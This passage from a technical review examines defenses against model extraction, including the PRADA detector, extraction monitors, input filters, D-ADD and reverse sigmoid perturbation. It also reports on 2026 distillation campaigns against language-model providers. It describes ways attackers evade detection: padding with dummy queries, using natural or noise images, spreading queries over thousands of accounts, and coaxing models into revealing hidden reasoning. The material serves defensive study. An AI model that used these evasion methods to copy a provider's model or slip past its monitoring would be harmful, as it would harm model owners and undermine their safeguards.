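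The owner decides how to respond to an alarm. The obvious response is to block the client. Juuti and colleagues also suggest returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker wrongly believes a query has crossed a decision boundary.

### How the researchers counted false alarms

The honest clients were simulated too. Each one sent 6,000 images chosen at random from a single source. Each classifier had three sources: its own dataset, images of random pixels, and either US Postal Service digits (for the digit classifier) or Belgian signs (for the sign classifier). There were five clients per source for each classifier, or 30 in all. The researchers split each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted a chunk as a false alarm if PRADA raised at least one alert in it.

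The percentage of chunks that raise an alarm can be much smaller than the percentage of clients flagged. At a rate of 0.6%, a client sending 6,000 queries has on average 0.7 chunks with an alarm. About seven in ten such clients would be flagged at some point if those chunks were spread as evenly as possible, but far fewer would be if a few clients accounted for most of them. The chunk rate does not show how many clients are affected, which an owner who blocks accounts at the first alarm needs to know.

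The researchers added a harder case for the traffic signs, in which a car approaching a sign photographs it repeatedly and sends every picture to the classifier. They simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each taken closer to the sign than the last, and ran the test five times with the sequences in different orders. Pictures within a sequence are close together but far from those in other sequences, so the distances between queries do not form a single bell curve even though the client is honest.

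### The attack that PRADA missed

At $\delta = 0.87$, PRADA raised no false alarms on the traffic signs, even from the image sequences, but it missed T-RND, as it did at 0.90. Juuti and colleagues attribute the misses to the attack's large steps, 64/255 of a pixel's range, which happened to put the crafted images about as far apart as natural photographs of signs.

With $\delta$ raised to 0.94, the detector caught T-RND after 440 queries, ten queries after the crafted images began. But at that setting, the car's image sequences caused many false alarms, which the 0.1% in the table excludes. None of the three settings reported for the traffic signs caught T-RND without also raising false alarms on the car's sequences.

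In the abstract, the researchers write that PRADA "can detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives". "Prior" covers the attacks by Tramèr's and Papernot's groups, and the claim holds for both attacks on both classifiers. It excludes T-RND, which the same paper introduced and which was the most dangerous attack there for anyone worried about adversarial examples. The researchers are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they concede that it may not be possible to deploy PRADA reliably in every setting.

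### Hiding an attack among dummy queries

Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the algorithm and even the value of $\delta$. This attacker can run a private copy of the detector and see how close $W$ is to the threshold, because everything else PRADA uses comes from the client's own queries and the labels returned for them.

An attacker's simplest adjustment is to change the step size until the distances between queries look natural, as T-RND did by accident. This may make the clone worse, since the best step size for evading PRADA may not be the best for learning about the model.

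The attacker can also keep the useful queries and add dummy queries to fill the gaps in the histogram. The API must put each dummy in the intended class, so that PRADA compares it with the right growing set, and the dummy's distance to the nearest member of that set must raise $W$. The researchers estimated how many dummies each attack would need.

| Classifier | Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries | Increase |
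|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Digits | Jacobian-based augmentation | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1000% |
| Signs | Jacobian-based augmentation | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Signs | T-RND, at $\delta=0.94$ | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Signs | Color shifts | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |

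These numbers are lower bounds on how many dummies a real attacker would need, because the researchers added suitable distances directly to $D$ without making images that had those distances.

Making the images was hard. Neither images of pure random noise nor real images of the right class with added noise evaded PRADA. In both cases the dummies formed one peak in the histogram and the useful queries another. The researchers then accepted only dummies whose nearest distance was within one or two standard deviations of the mean. That also failed, because the distance depended mostly on the underlying image unless the noise was very strong, and strong noise brought back the two peaks. Finally, they tried sending a dummy only if $W$ would stay above $\delta$. After about 50 dummies, they had to search through thousands of candidates to find one that qualified.

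This is decent evidence that quick fixes do not work for an attacker who relies on crafted images. The cost of the queries is a weaker deterrent. At Google's minimum price in 2016, even the most expensive combination in the table, 109,990 queries, would have cost $55. An attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and *FlowGuard* (2026) confirmed it in tests.

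### Ordinary photographs from unrelated datasets

The Knockoff attack doesn't need dummy queries because its queries are ordinary photographs, none of them made from an earlier query. The distances between these photographs can look as natural as those between an honest client's queries. PRADA's assumption that attackers have to craft their queries does not hold for this attack.

Juuti and colleagues had limited their work to attackers with few natural images, so this failure is outside what they set out to prevent. Four of them and another colleague soon wrote *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, where they noted that no detector had yet been designed for attacks that use natural images. They also concluded that no existing detector, including the one they proposed there, applies if the attacker has images from the same source as the owner's training data.

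Others made the same criticism of PRADA. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, argued that photographs from an unrelated dataset are not correlated, so a detector that looks for correlated queries will miss them. They did not test this. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested it in *ActiveThief* with an attack that selects the most useful 10–30% of a public dataset as queries, and PRADA failed to detect it.

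*HODA* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, reports a larger test of PRADA, with 10,000 simulated honest clients and 10,000 attackers for each attack. With a CIFAR-10 classifier as the target and 500 queries per client, PRADA caught 94% and 97% of attackers using two forms of Jacobian-based augmentation. It caught 4.4% or 1.6% of Knockoff attackers, depending on which photographs they sent. Against a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PRADA needed 1,000 queries to catch 67% and 74% of the Jacobian-based attackers, and it caught none of the Knockoff attackers. False alarms were very rare in all the tests.

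The detection rate depends on where the owner sets $\delta$, but a measure called AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest client. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rates the honest client as more suspicious.

*D-ADD*, which also proposes its own detector, reports this measure for PRADA on five pairs of datasets. In each case, honest clients sent test images of the kind the classifier was built for, and attackers sent images from another dataset.

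| Owner's classifier | Attacker's images | AUROC of PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.63 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.86 |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 0.98 |

PRADA's performance on natural images varied. It was useless on the second and third pairs but very good on the last. If set to let 95% of honest clients through, it would also let through 95.5% of the attackers on CIFAR-10, but only 17.7% on the flowers.

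The two papers even disagree about which attacks are hard to detect. For attacks on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 photographs, *HODA* reports an AUROC of 0.86 after 500 queries, while *D-ADD* reports 0.42. For the reverse attack, *HODA* reports 0.13 after 1,000 queries and *D-ADD* reports 0.86. The classifiers and test details differed, but such differences should not make a reliable signal fail.

Another result in *D-ADD* suggests that PRADA is unstable because, when both sides send natural images, the choice of datasets determines whose distances look closer to a normal distribution. The researchers kept the attacker's CIFAR-100 photographs fixed and changed what the honest clients sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier. PRADA's AUROC rose from 0.42 to 0.91 when honest clients sent photographs from STL-10, a similar dataset. It was 0.69 when they sent only seven of the classes and 0.98 when they sent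 only three.

Both sets of tests come from researchers promoting a competing detector. Their results are still credible, because they match what PRADA's design would lead one to expect, and because *HODA* confirms that PRADA works well against one of the attacks it was built for. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also says that PRADA applies only to attackers who make queries by altering or combining images from the classifier's own field.

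### Altered images without telltale distances

Even an attacker who does alter images can avoid spikes if the alterations vary in size. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes an attack that estimates the original model's gradients by changing part of a photograph and measuring how the API's scores change. PRADA easily detected the standard version, which uses small finite differences. The new version changes patches of similar neighboring pixels, known as superpixels. PRADA flagged a few of these queries at the start and none later, when the distances were close to a normal distribution.

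This is likely because the patches vary in size. If every pixel in a patch changes by the same amount, the distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so changing 100 pixels moves the image ten times as far as changing one pixel. The queries are just as artificial as before, but the distances between them no longer cluster around a few values.

PRADA has also failed outside image classification. *Dagger* (2026) reports an attack on graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, and PRADA apparently did not detect it.

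### Queries that start as noise

Yuan and colleagues ran PRADA on 300,000 queries from the first five rounds of their ES Attack on a digit classifier, and it flagged none of them. The ES Attack sends adjusted noise instead of real images.

They believe that the distances between the images were too small for PRADA to detect, because the images start as noise. This explanation is doubtful because $W$ depends on the shape of the histogram, not its scale. If every distance were ten times smaller, the numerator and denominator of the formula would both shrink by a factor of 100, and $W$ would stay the same.

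The noise itself is a better explanation. Two independent noise images with 784 pixels, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, are about 40 apart, give or take 1, and such distances are roughly normally distributed. The attacker then makes 30 adjustments of around 0.01 per pixel, which move a pixel by roughly 0.3 at most. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the finished images are still mostly noise. PRADA's original tests counted clients who sent random pixels as honest, and the distances between their queries were close to normally distributed. The ES Attack does use the clone to craft its queries, but it starts each image from fresh noise instead of an earlier query, so its queries aren't separated by a fixed step that PRADA could detect.

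The test covered only a small part of the attack, which sends around 120 million queries. Later images might be easier to detect, though each also starts from fresh noise. PRADA doesn't check the content of the images or their number, but an owner could catch this attacker with either check, since random noise looks nothing like a digit and few honest clients send that many queries.

### Memory and time

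PRADA has to store each client's growing sets. In the original tests, the sets for an attacker using Jacobian-based augmentation took up about 55 kilobytes on the digit classifier and 3.2 megabytes on the traffic-sign classifier before PRADA raised an alarm. Honest clients needed more storage because no alarm stopped their sets from growing. After 6,000 queries, PRADA had kept about 3,000 traffic-sign images per client, which took up 28 to 30 megabytes.

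Juuti and colleagues consider this much storage reasonable for a service with a few hundred clients at a time, which would need a few gigabytes. A million clients with records of 30 megabytes would need 30 terabytes. The traffic-sign classifier used images 32 pixels square, but many image classifiers take images 224 pixels square, which have 49 times as many pixels. If storage grew in proportion, each client's record would take about 1.5 gigabytes. In the tests in *HODA*, PRADA kept an average of 471 of a client's first 500 images, so storing only the growing set saves little space at first.

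PRADA takes longer to check each new query as its record grows, because it compares the query with every stored image in its class and then repeats the test of normality. Yuan and colleagues needed about 33 hours to check their 300,000 images, or 2.46 images per second, and called the method impractical for a commercial API. At that speed, checking all 120 million queries of the ES Attack would take about a year and a half. Testing for normality only once every 50 queries would save some of this time and delay alarms slightly, but PRADA would still have to make all the comparisons.

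## Tracking what a client has learned and which inputs it sends

PRADA measures how a client spaces its queries, which reveals little about how much of the model the client has learned. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues tried to measure this directly in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017). (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service.) The cloud company that hosts a model runs their extraction monitor, which uses every query and answer to estimate what percentage of the model each client could reconstruct, called the extraction status. The model's owner chooses a threshold, and the monitor sends a warning when a client passes it.

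Kesarwani and colleagues designed the monitor for decision trees and proposed two ways to calculate the status.

### Information gain

The monitor can train its own decision tree on the client's queries and the API's answers, much as a thief would. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set $S$, which consists of labeled examples that the owner supplies and that resemble the training data. The check uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is:

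$$H(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples in class $i$. The entropy is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if two classes are equally common. A tree $T$ sends each example to one of its leaves, so each leaf $l$ receives a subset $S_l$. If the tree separates the classes well, these subsets are less mixed than the whole set. The information gain is the resulting drop in entropy:

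$$IG(S,T) = H(S) - \sum_l \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\, H(S_l).$$

The extraction status compares the gain of the client's tree, $T_u$, with that of the owner's tree, $T_O$:

$$\text{status} = 100 \times \frac{IG(S,T_u)}{IG(S,T_O)}.$$

Suppose a lender's validation set has ten applicants, five labeled "approve" and five "refuse". The owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1. The client's tree has two leaves, one with four approvals and one refusal, the other with one approval and four refusals. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.72, so the gain is 0.28 and the status is 28%. Even at 28%, the client's tree makes the right decision for eight of the ten applicants.

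The measure can also be too high. It depends on how mixed each leaf is, not on whether the client's tree gives the leaf the right label. If a tree has so many leaves that each receives only one validation example, every leaf has zero entropy and the client gets the highest possible score, even if the tree's predictions are wrong. This is a risk with small datasets. Kesarwani and colleagues used 5–10% of each dataset for validation, which is only about 20 to 40 people in their 412-person survey about steak.

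### Coverage of the input space

Storing every query and repeatedly training new trees takes a lot of storage and computation, so the other measure uses only a short summary of each client's queries. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of every feature among the queries that reached that leaf. These limits define a box inside the larger box of inputs that the leaf covers, so any input within the limits reaches that leaf too. BigML's answers revealed which leaf a query had reached, so a client could predict the label anywhere in the smaller box without sending another query.

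The volume of the box in leaf $l$ is the product of its side lengths, one for each feature $j$:

$$V_l = \prod_j (\max\nolimits_{lj} - \min\nolimits_{lj}).$$

The monitor adds up these volumes for all the leaves of a class $c$, divides by the total volume $V_c$ that the owner's tree assigns to the class, and weights the result by the share $p_c$ of the training data in that class:

$$\text{status} = 100 \times \sum_c p_c \, \frac{\sum_{l \in c} V_l}{V_c}.$$

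Take a lender's tree with two features, income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A client has sent seven queries.

| Leaf | Decision | Area | Queries (income, savings) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 6, savings below 5 | Refuse | 30 | (1, 0), (4, 4) | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Income below 6, savings 5 or more | Approve | 30 | (1, 6), (5, 9) | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Income 6 or more, savings below 2.5 | Refuse | 10 | (8, 1) | 0 |
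| Income 6 or more, savings 2.5 or more | Approve | 30 | (7, 3), (9, 9) | 2 × 6 = 12 |

The client has covered 12 of the 40 units of "refuse" (30%) and 24 of the 60 units of "approve" (40%). The single query in the third leaf adds no coverage, because a point has no area. If 70% of the training data are approvals, the status is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%.

Volume is hard to interpret when there are many features. A client whose queries span 90% of each feature's range in a leaf covers 81% of the leaf if there are two features, but only 2% if there are 37, the number in the largest dataset the researchers used. The measure also leaves out categorical features, such as occupation, because they have no length to multiply.

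### Tests on BigML's trees

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four decision trees that Tramèr's group had trained on BigML. The trees predicted a taxpayer's state, a person's happiness, how someone likes steak cooked, and whether Gmail would mark an email as important. They simulated two attacks, one that sent random queries and one that used the Tramèr group's method of finding a tree's leaves one at a time. They compared the monitor's extraction status with how closely the clone's predictions matched the original tree's.

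Coverage followed agreement fairly closely in both attacks. Information gain was much higher than agreement early in the leaf-finding attack, because that attack uses its queries only to locate the edges of leaves, while the monitor trains its tree on every query. The high reading is still useful to an owner, since the attacker could train a tree on the same queries at any time.

The monitor can also estimate what a group of clients could learn by sharing answers. Checking every group would take too long, since 1,000 clients form about 8 trillion groups of five. Instead, the monitor starts with the client who has learned most, then repeatedly adds whichever client raises the group's status most. For a group of five, this takes fewer than 5,000 calculations.

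The researchers had ten clients run the leaf-finding attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each, coverage was 28% for the most advanced client, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. Pooled coverage therefore rises as attackers share more answers, but the tests do not show that the monitor can tell colluders from strangers, because every client was an attacker.

### Deep networks and busy honest clients

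Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, object that the monitor depends too heavily on a decision tree. A decision tree is a poor substitute for a deep network. A small color photograph from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary tree tests one number at a time. It would learn little about telling cats from dogs from the same answers that let a thief train a good clone, so the information gain would be low even while the theft was succeeding. Coverage also fails, because a deep network has no short list of leaves to cover. Kesarwani and colleagues left other kinds of model to future work.

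Honest clients who use a model heavily also learn a lot about it. A bank that sends every loan application in a region to the lender's API might cover most of the tree within months, without planning to copy it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, warn that the monitor may raise many false alarms for honest clients and that its substitute models use a lot of memory. The memory problem applies mainly to information gain, since the coverage summary needs only two numbers per feature and leaf. The false alarms are harder to avoid, because the monitor measures what a client could do with the answers, regardless of what the client intends.

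For this reason, the extraction status may be more useful for setting prices than for warning of an attack. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest that owners could charge a client more as it learns more about the model. Owners would find this easier to defend than blocking one of their best customers.

### Judging the inputs themselves

A client who sends a bird classifier photographs of trucks and furniture looks suspicious, no matter how the queries are spaced. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes a filter that uses this clue against the Knockoff attack. The filter is a second classifier, placed in front of the API, that detects whether each input resembles the owner's training data.

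The researchers trained the filter on the owner's training images and 90,000 photographs from ImageNet, which stood in for an attacker's queries. They used a 101-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with logistic regression, and froze the rest. An owner can train the new layer in minutes on an ordinary processor. On the bird dataset, this filter caught 93% of attack queries and passed 93% of honest ones. An 18-layer network trained from scratch caught 86% and passed 83%.

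In the main test, honest clients sent the owner's test images and the attacker sent 10,000 new ImageNet photographs. The table also shows how well an unhindered Knockoff attack worked with 100,000 queries.

| Owner's classifier | Owner's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Attack queries caught | Honest queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 kinds | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 56% |
| Birds, 200 species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 93% |
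| Eye disease, 5 grades | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, 43 kinds | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 96% |

The results barely changed when the attacker used OpenImages, another public collection, so the filter was not relying only on features specific to ImageNet. The filter works best for specialized classifiers. It failed on everyday objects because 42% of their categories also appear in ImageNet, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for that use.

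If the bird filter rejects 93% of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, an attacker still has about 84,000 usable queries, probably including many of the bird pictures. If the API openly refused the rest, the attacker could find the usable ones by sending the whole collection, for about $600 at Google's 2016 minimum price. An API could avoid revealing which inputs pass by answering suspicious ones falsely.

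If 1% of 10,000 queries to the bird classifier came from attackers, the filter would flag 93 of those 100 queries, but also 693 of the 9,900 honest ones. Honest clients in practice would probably trigger more false alarms than the simulated ones, whose photographs came from the same dataset as the owner's.

Such a filter offers little protection against an attacker whose images resemble the owner's. In the worst case, the researchers expect it to do no better than random guessing. They do not consider this case rare, because search engines and data vendors supply images on almost any subject. Someone who guesses that an API identifies birds can easily collect pictures of birds, even without knowing which species they show.

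### Judging an account's recent queries

An account's queries provide stronger evidence together than separately. An honest client of the bird classifier would trigger the filter on about 7% of queries and a Knockoff attacker on about 93%, so a few dozen queries from one account would usually be enough to distinguish the two. *D-ADD* (2025) keeps a window of each account's latest queries, 16 or 32 in most tests, and compares the whole window with the training data.

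The comparison uses features, the numbers that the owner's network computes from an image just before it assigns the scores. For each class $c$, D-ADD stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' features. It calculates the same quantities, $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$, for the $n_c$ queries in the account's window of $N$ that the network put in that class. The account's score is

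$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\left(\|\mu_c-\mu_c^a\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c+\Sigma_c^a-2(\Sigma_c\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\right]\right).$$

The first term grows with the distance between the account's average image and the training average, and the second grows with the difference in spread between the two sets of images. The comparison is made class by class, so an honest client who sends only three kinds of animal does not look unusual. D-ADD also shifts each query's features toward the classes that received high scores, which reduces false alarms when honest clients' photographs have unusual backgrounds or resolution. While an account's score is above a threshold, the API returns random answers.

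Against the Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10, this defense lowered the clone's accuracy from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the owner's model stayed at 94.3%. Random answers also work against label-only attackers. Against Sanyal and colleagues' attack, they lowered the clone's accuracy from 89.0% to 10.2%.

The researchers also tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images among the others. The resulting clone reached only 27.5% accuracy, whereas a clone trained on the 5,000 images alone reached 70.5%. They count this as a success because mixing made the clone worse. But the attacker could send only the genuine images, which should not trigger D-ADD, and get the better clone.

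### Attackers with many accounts

PRADA, the extraction monitor and D-ADD all keep separate records for each client, so an attacker can weaken them by opening more accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. PRADA does not run its first test until it has more than 100 distances, so an attacker could send 50,000 queries from 500 accounts without being tested. D-ADD reacts faster, but it fills a new account's window with training images to avoid early false alarms, which probably gives every new account a few correct answers. If each account yielded ten, an attacker would need 5,000 accounts to collect 50,000 correct answers. The D-ADD paper acknowledges this weakness but predicts that the cost of setting up thousands of accounts will deter attackers.

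The filter in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* avoids the problem because it judges each query regardless of which account sent it. Counting flags per account reduces false alarms but brings the problem back.

If the owner knows which accounts belong together, pooling lets the owner treat them as one client. Finding those accounts is difficult. Any group of busy customers will jointly know much of the model, so a high pooled status is poor evidence of collusion. The extraction monitor's selection method can also miss real collusion. In the lender's example, an account that has sent one query to each leaf has covered no area. If an attacker used only such accounts, each would stay at zero and the method would have no client to start from, even though the accounts together might cover the whole tree.

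Yao and colleagues tried to link accounts by their queries, using a method called FDINET. It measures how far each query lies from typical training images in the layers of the owner's network. Queries from the same attack tend to deviate in similar ways, and FDINET used this similarity to identify colluding accounts with a promising accuracy of more than 91%. But if colluders were rare among a service's customers, even a small error rate would implicate many honest accounts. An attacker could also try to keep accounts from being linked by sending a different kind of image from each one.

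Owners can make accounts more expensive instead. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries. At Google's 2016 minimum price that is $50 per account, so an attacker who spreads 50,000 queries over 500 accounts would pay $25,000 instead of $25. The charge would also drive away small customers. The researchers conclude that upfront charges, identity checks and rate limits can only slow an attack.

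### What model providers reported in 2026

Companies that sell access to large language models now face attackers with thousands of accounts. These companies call the problem distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its Claude models' abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account.

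Anthropic linked the accounts partly through evidence that the academic detectors do not use, such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. The queries also helped, because a request for careful data analysis is harmless on its own but forms a pattern when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

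The cost of setting up accounts had not deterred these attackers. Resellers supplied access through large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers, which makes the combined traffic look more ordinary.

Attackers can also spread their queries over several companies. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that some intermediaries automatically obscure information about the user. The agencies advise model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare their records, in effect pooling them across companies. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

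OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on September 30 that it had stopped a campaign dating back to early July. The operators had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. By November, the company was banning whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI statement.

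In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. The company had also restricted access to Claude's reasoning and begun blocking attempts to extract it, so the reduction does not show how well Anthropic links accounts. The figure would also exclude any campaign that Anthropic did not detect. Blocking the distillers it did detect was expensive because they pay for their queries, and Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

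## Distorting confidence scores while keeping the top label

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed a defense called reverse sigmoid, in which the API gives every client false confidence scores but tries to keep the true top label. Clients who need only the label should lose nothing, while an attacker who trains a model on the scores learns from false data. Because the API treats all clients alike, it doesn't have to tell attackers from customers, as a detector does, and an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. The researchers wanted to make the scores so harmful to training that an attacker would discard them and train on labels alone, which takes more queries. They did not expect to stop theft altogether.

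### The formula

Lee and colleagues first considered a clone that already matches the original perfectly, and worked out which false scores would give it the highest cross-entropy. Those scores move probability from the top class to the least likely ones. In the extreme version, the API would subtract a fixed amount from the top score and add the same amount to the low ones. Nearly all inputs with the same label would then get the same scores, so the researchers chose a smoother version that keeps some of the original information.

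It uses the sigmoid function, $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and its inverse, the logit $s^{-1}(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. The API subtracts $r(y)$ from each score and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$r(y) = \beta\left(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \frac{y_j - r(y_j)}{\sum_k \left(y_k - r(y_k)\right)}.$$

The adjustment $r(y)$ is positive for scores above one half, which it lowers, and negative for scores below one half, which it raises. Its size never exceeds $\beta/2$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly it approaches that limit as a score nears 0 or 1.

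Suppose the garden camera's classifier gives a picture scores of 0.90 for fox, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for cat, and the owner sets $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

| | Fox | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Logit | 2.197 | −2.442 | −3.892 |
| Sigmoid of 0.2 × logit | 0.608 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.108 | −0.120 | −0.185 |
| Result | 0.792 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
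| Published score (result ÷ 1.197) | 0.662 | 0.167 | 0.172 |

Fox still has the highest score, but cat now scores higher than dog. The L1 distance between the true and published scores is 0.48. If a clone had learned the true scores perfectly, the distortion would raise its cross-entropy on this picture from 0.38 to 1.16, so further training on the published scores would move it away from the true ones.

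A clone that reproduced the published scores exactly would still answer "fox". The defense probably hurts clones because it shrinks the top class's lead, so small errors in training can put another class first.

Reverse sigmoid is easy to add to a trained model because it only changes the model's output. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes it in its *art.defences.postprocessor* module, with defaults of $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

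### Two true answers behind one published answer

Lee and colleagues chose a curve that makes it difficult for an attacker who knows the formula to recover the true scores. With the settings in the example, a true score of 0 becomes 0.5 before rescaling. As the true score rises to 0.05, the result falls to about 0.193, and then it climbs again. Most low results could therefore come from two different true scores. For example, 0.02 and 0.094 both become 0.205. The same happens near the top, where 0.90 and 0.982 both become 0.792.

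Rescaling does not resolve the ambiguity. The API would publish the same scores, 0.662, 0.167 and 0.172, if the classifier's true scores were fox 0.8822, dog 0.0294 and cat 0.0884. Cat is then three times as likely as dog, whereas in the earlier example dog is four times as likely as cat. The thief can't tell from this one answer which set of scores is the true one, even knowing $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

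Lee and colleagues point out that two candidate scores for each of $K$ classes give up to $2^K$ combinations per answer. The true scores must sum to 1, which rules out many combinations, but more than one can remain, as the example shows.

### When the top label changes

The original problem required keeping the top label, but the final formula doesn't enforce this. The label is safest when one class dominates. When the classifier is unsure, the boost for near-zero scores can push a very unlikely class to the top. For example, if the camera had a fourth class, horse, a picture might score fox 0.40, dog 0.35, cat 0.25 and horse 0.000001. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, fox would become 0.42 before rescaling and horse would become 0.44, so the API would report a horse.

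An owner can prevent this by checking each answer and reducing $\beta$ when the top label would change. Without this check, reverse sigmoid usually keeps the top label, but not always.

### Tests on six datasets

Lee and colleagues tested the defense on five image datasets and one set of film reviews. For the image datasets, they set aside a third of the training data and gave the attacker unlabeled images from it. The attacker sent up to 19,200 queries and trained a clone on the returned scores, shifting and flipping the images during training to create more examples.

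| Dataset | Clone agreement, no defense | Clone agreement, reverse sigmoid | Answers that kept the top label | Owner's accuracy, before and after | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93% | 68% | 99% | 99%, 99% | 1.7 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 95% | 70% | 99% | 87%, 87% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 85% | 75%, 73% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 2% | 100% | 43%, 43% | 1.5 to 2 |
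| STL-10 | 62% | 37% | 99% | 51%, 51% | 1.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 84% | 60% | 100% | 81%, 81% | 0.8 |

The last column shows the researchers' reported average change per class, multiplied by the number of classes. They report an average change of 0.48 for CIFAR-10, which must be a mistake because ten scores that sum to 1 cannot change by more than 0.2 each on average.

Agreement fell by at least 24 percentage points on every dataset, and the owner's accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, though, the API changed the top label in 15% of its answers. The owner's accuracy there fell by only two points, perhaps because many of the labels it changed were already wrong.

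A distance of 1.7 on the digits is a very large distortion. When the classifier is almost certain of a digit, the API returns a top score of only about 0.15 and divides the rest among the other nine digits. If all ten digits had the same score, each would get 0.10.

The researchers also tuned $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each dataset, looking for the settings that distorted the scores least while lowering the clone's performance by at least 20 points. They measured that drop with the same attack, so the table shows how well the defense can do when the owner knows which attack to expect.

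"Defending Against Neural Network Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations" argues that reverse sigmoid protects accurate models best, which would be useful because those are the ones worth stealing. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy was 37 points below the original's when the original model had 75% accuracy, but only 1 point below when the original had 24%. But these gaps include any accuracy the clone would have lost without a defense. A clone of the weaker model also had little accuracy to lose, since guessing would score 10%.

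### Random noise instead of a formula

An owner could add random numbers to the scores, and Lee and colleagues tried several versions of this. The simplest adds uniform noise to every score, which changes some of the top labels. Another adds noise but keeps the classes in their original order, so the top label never changes.

| Dataset | Uniform noise: answers that kept the label | Uniform noise: clone agreement | Order-keeping noise: clone agreement | Reverse sigmoid: clone agreement |
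|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60% | 98% | 87% | 68% |
| Clothing | 56% | 9% | 95% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82% | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 55% | 12% | 55% | 37% |
| Film reviews | 72% | 60% | 76% | 60% |

Noise added to the digit classifier's answers gave customers the wrong label for 40% of their queries, yet the attacker's copy still matched the original on 98% of test images. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of training examples, but a customer who asks about one picture has nothing to average. The same kind of noise ruined the copy of the clothing classifier, so an owner could not predict the effect without testing it.

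That clone of the digit classifier also did five points better than the one trained on clean scores, which reached 93%. Noise should not improve a clone that much, so differences of this size in these tables may be due to chance.

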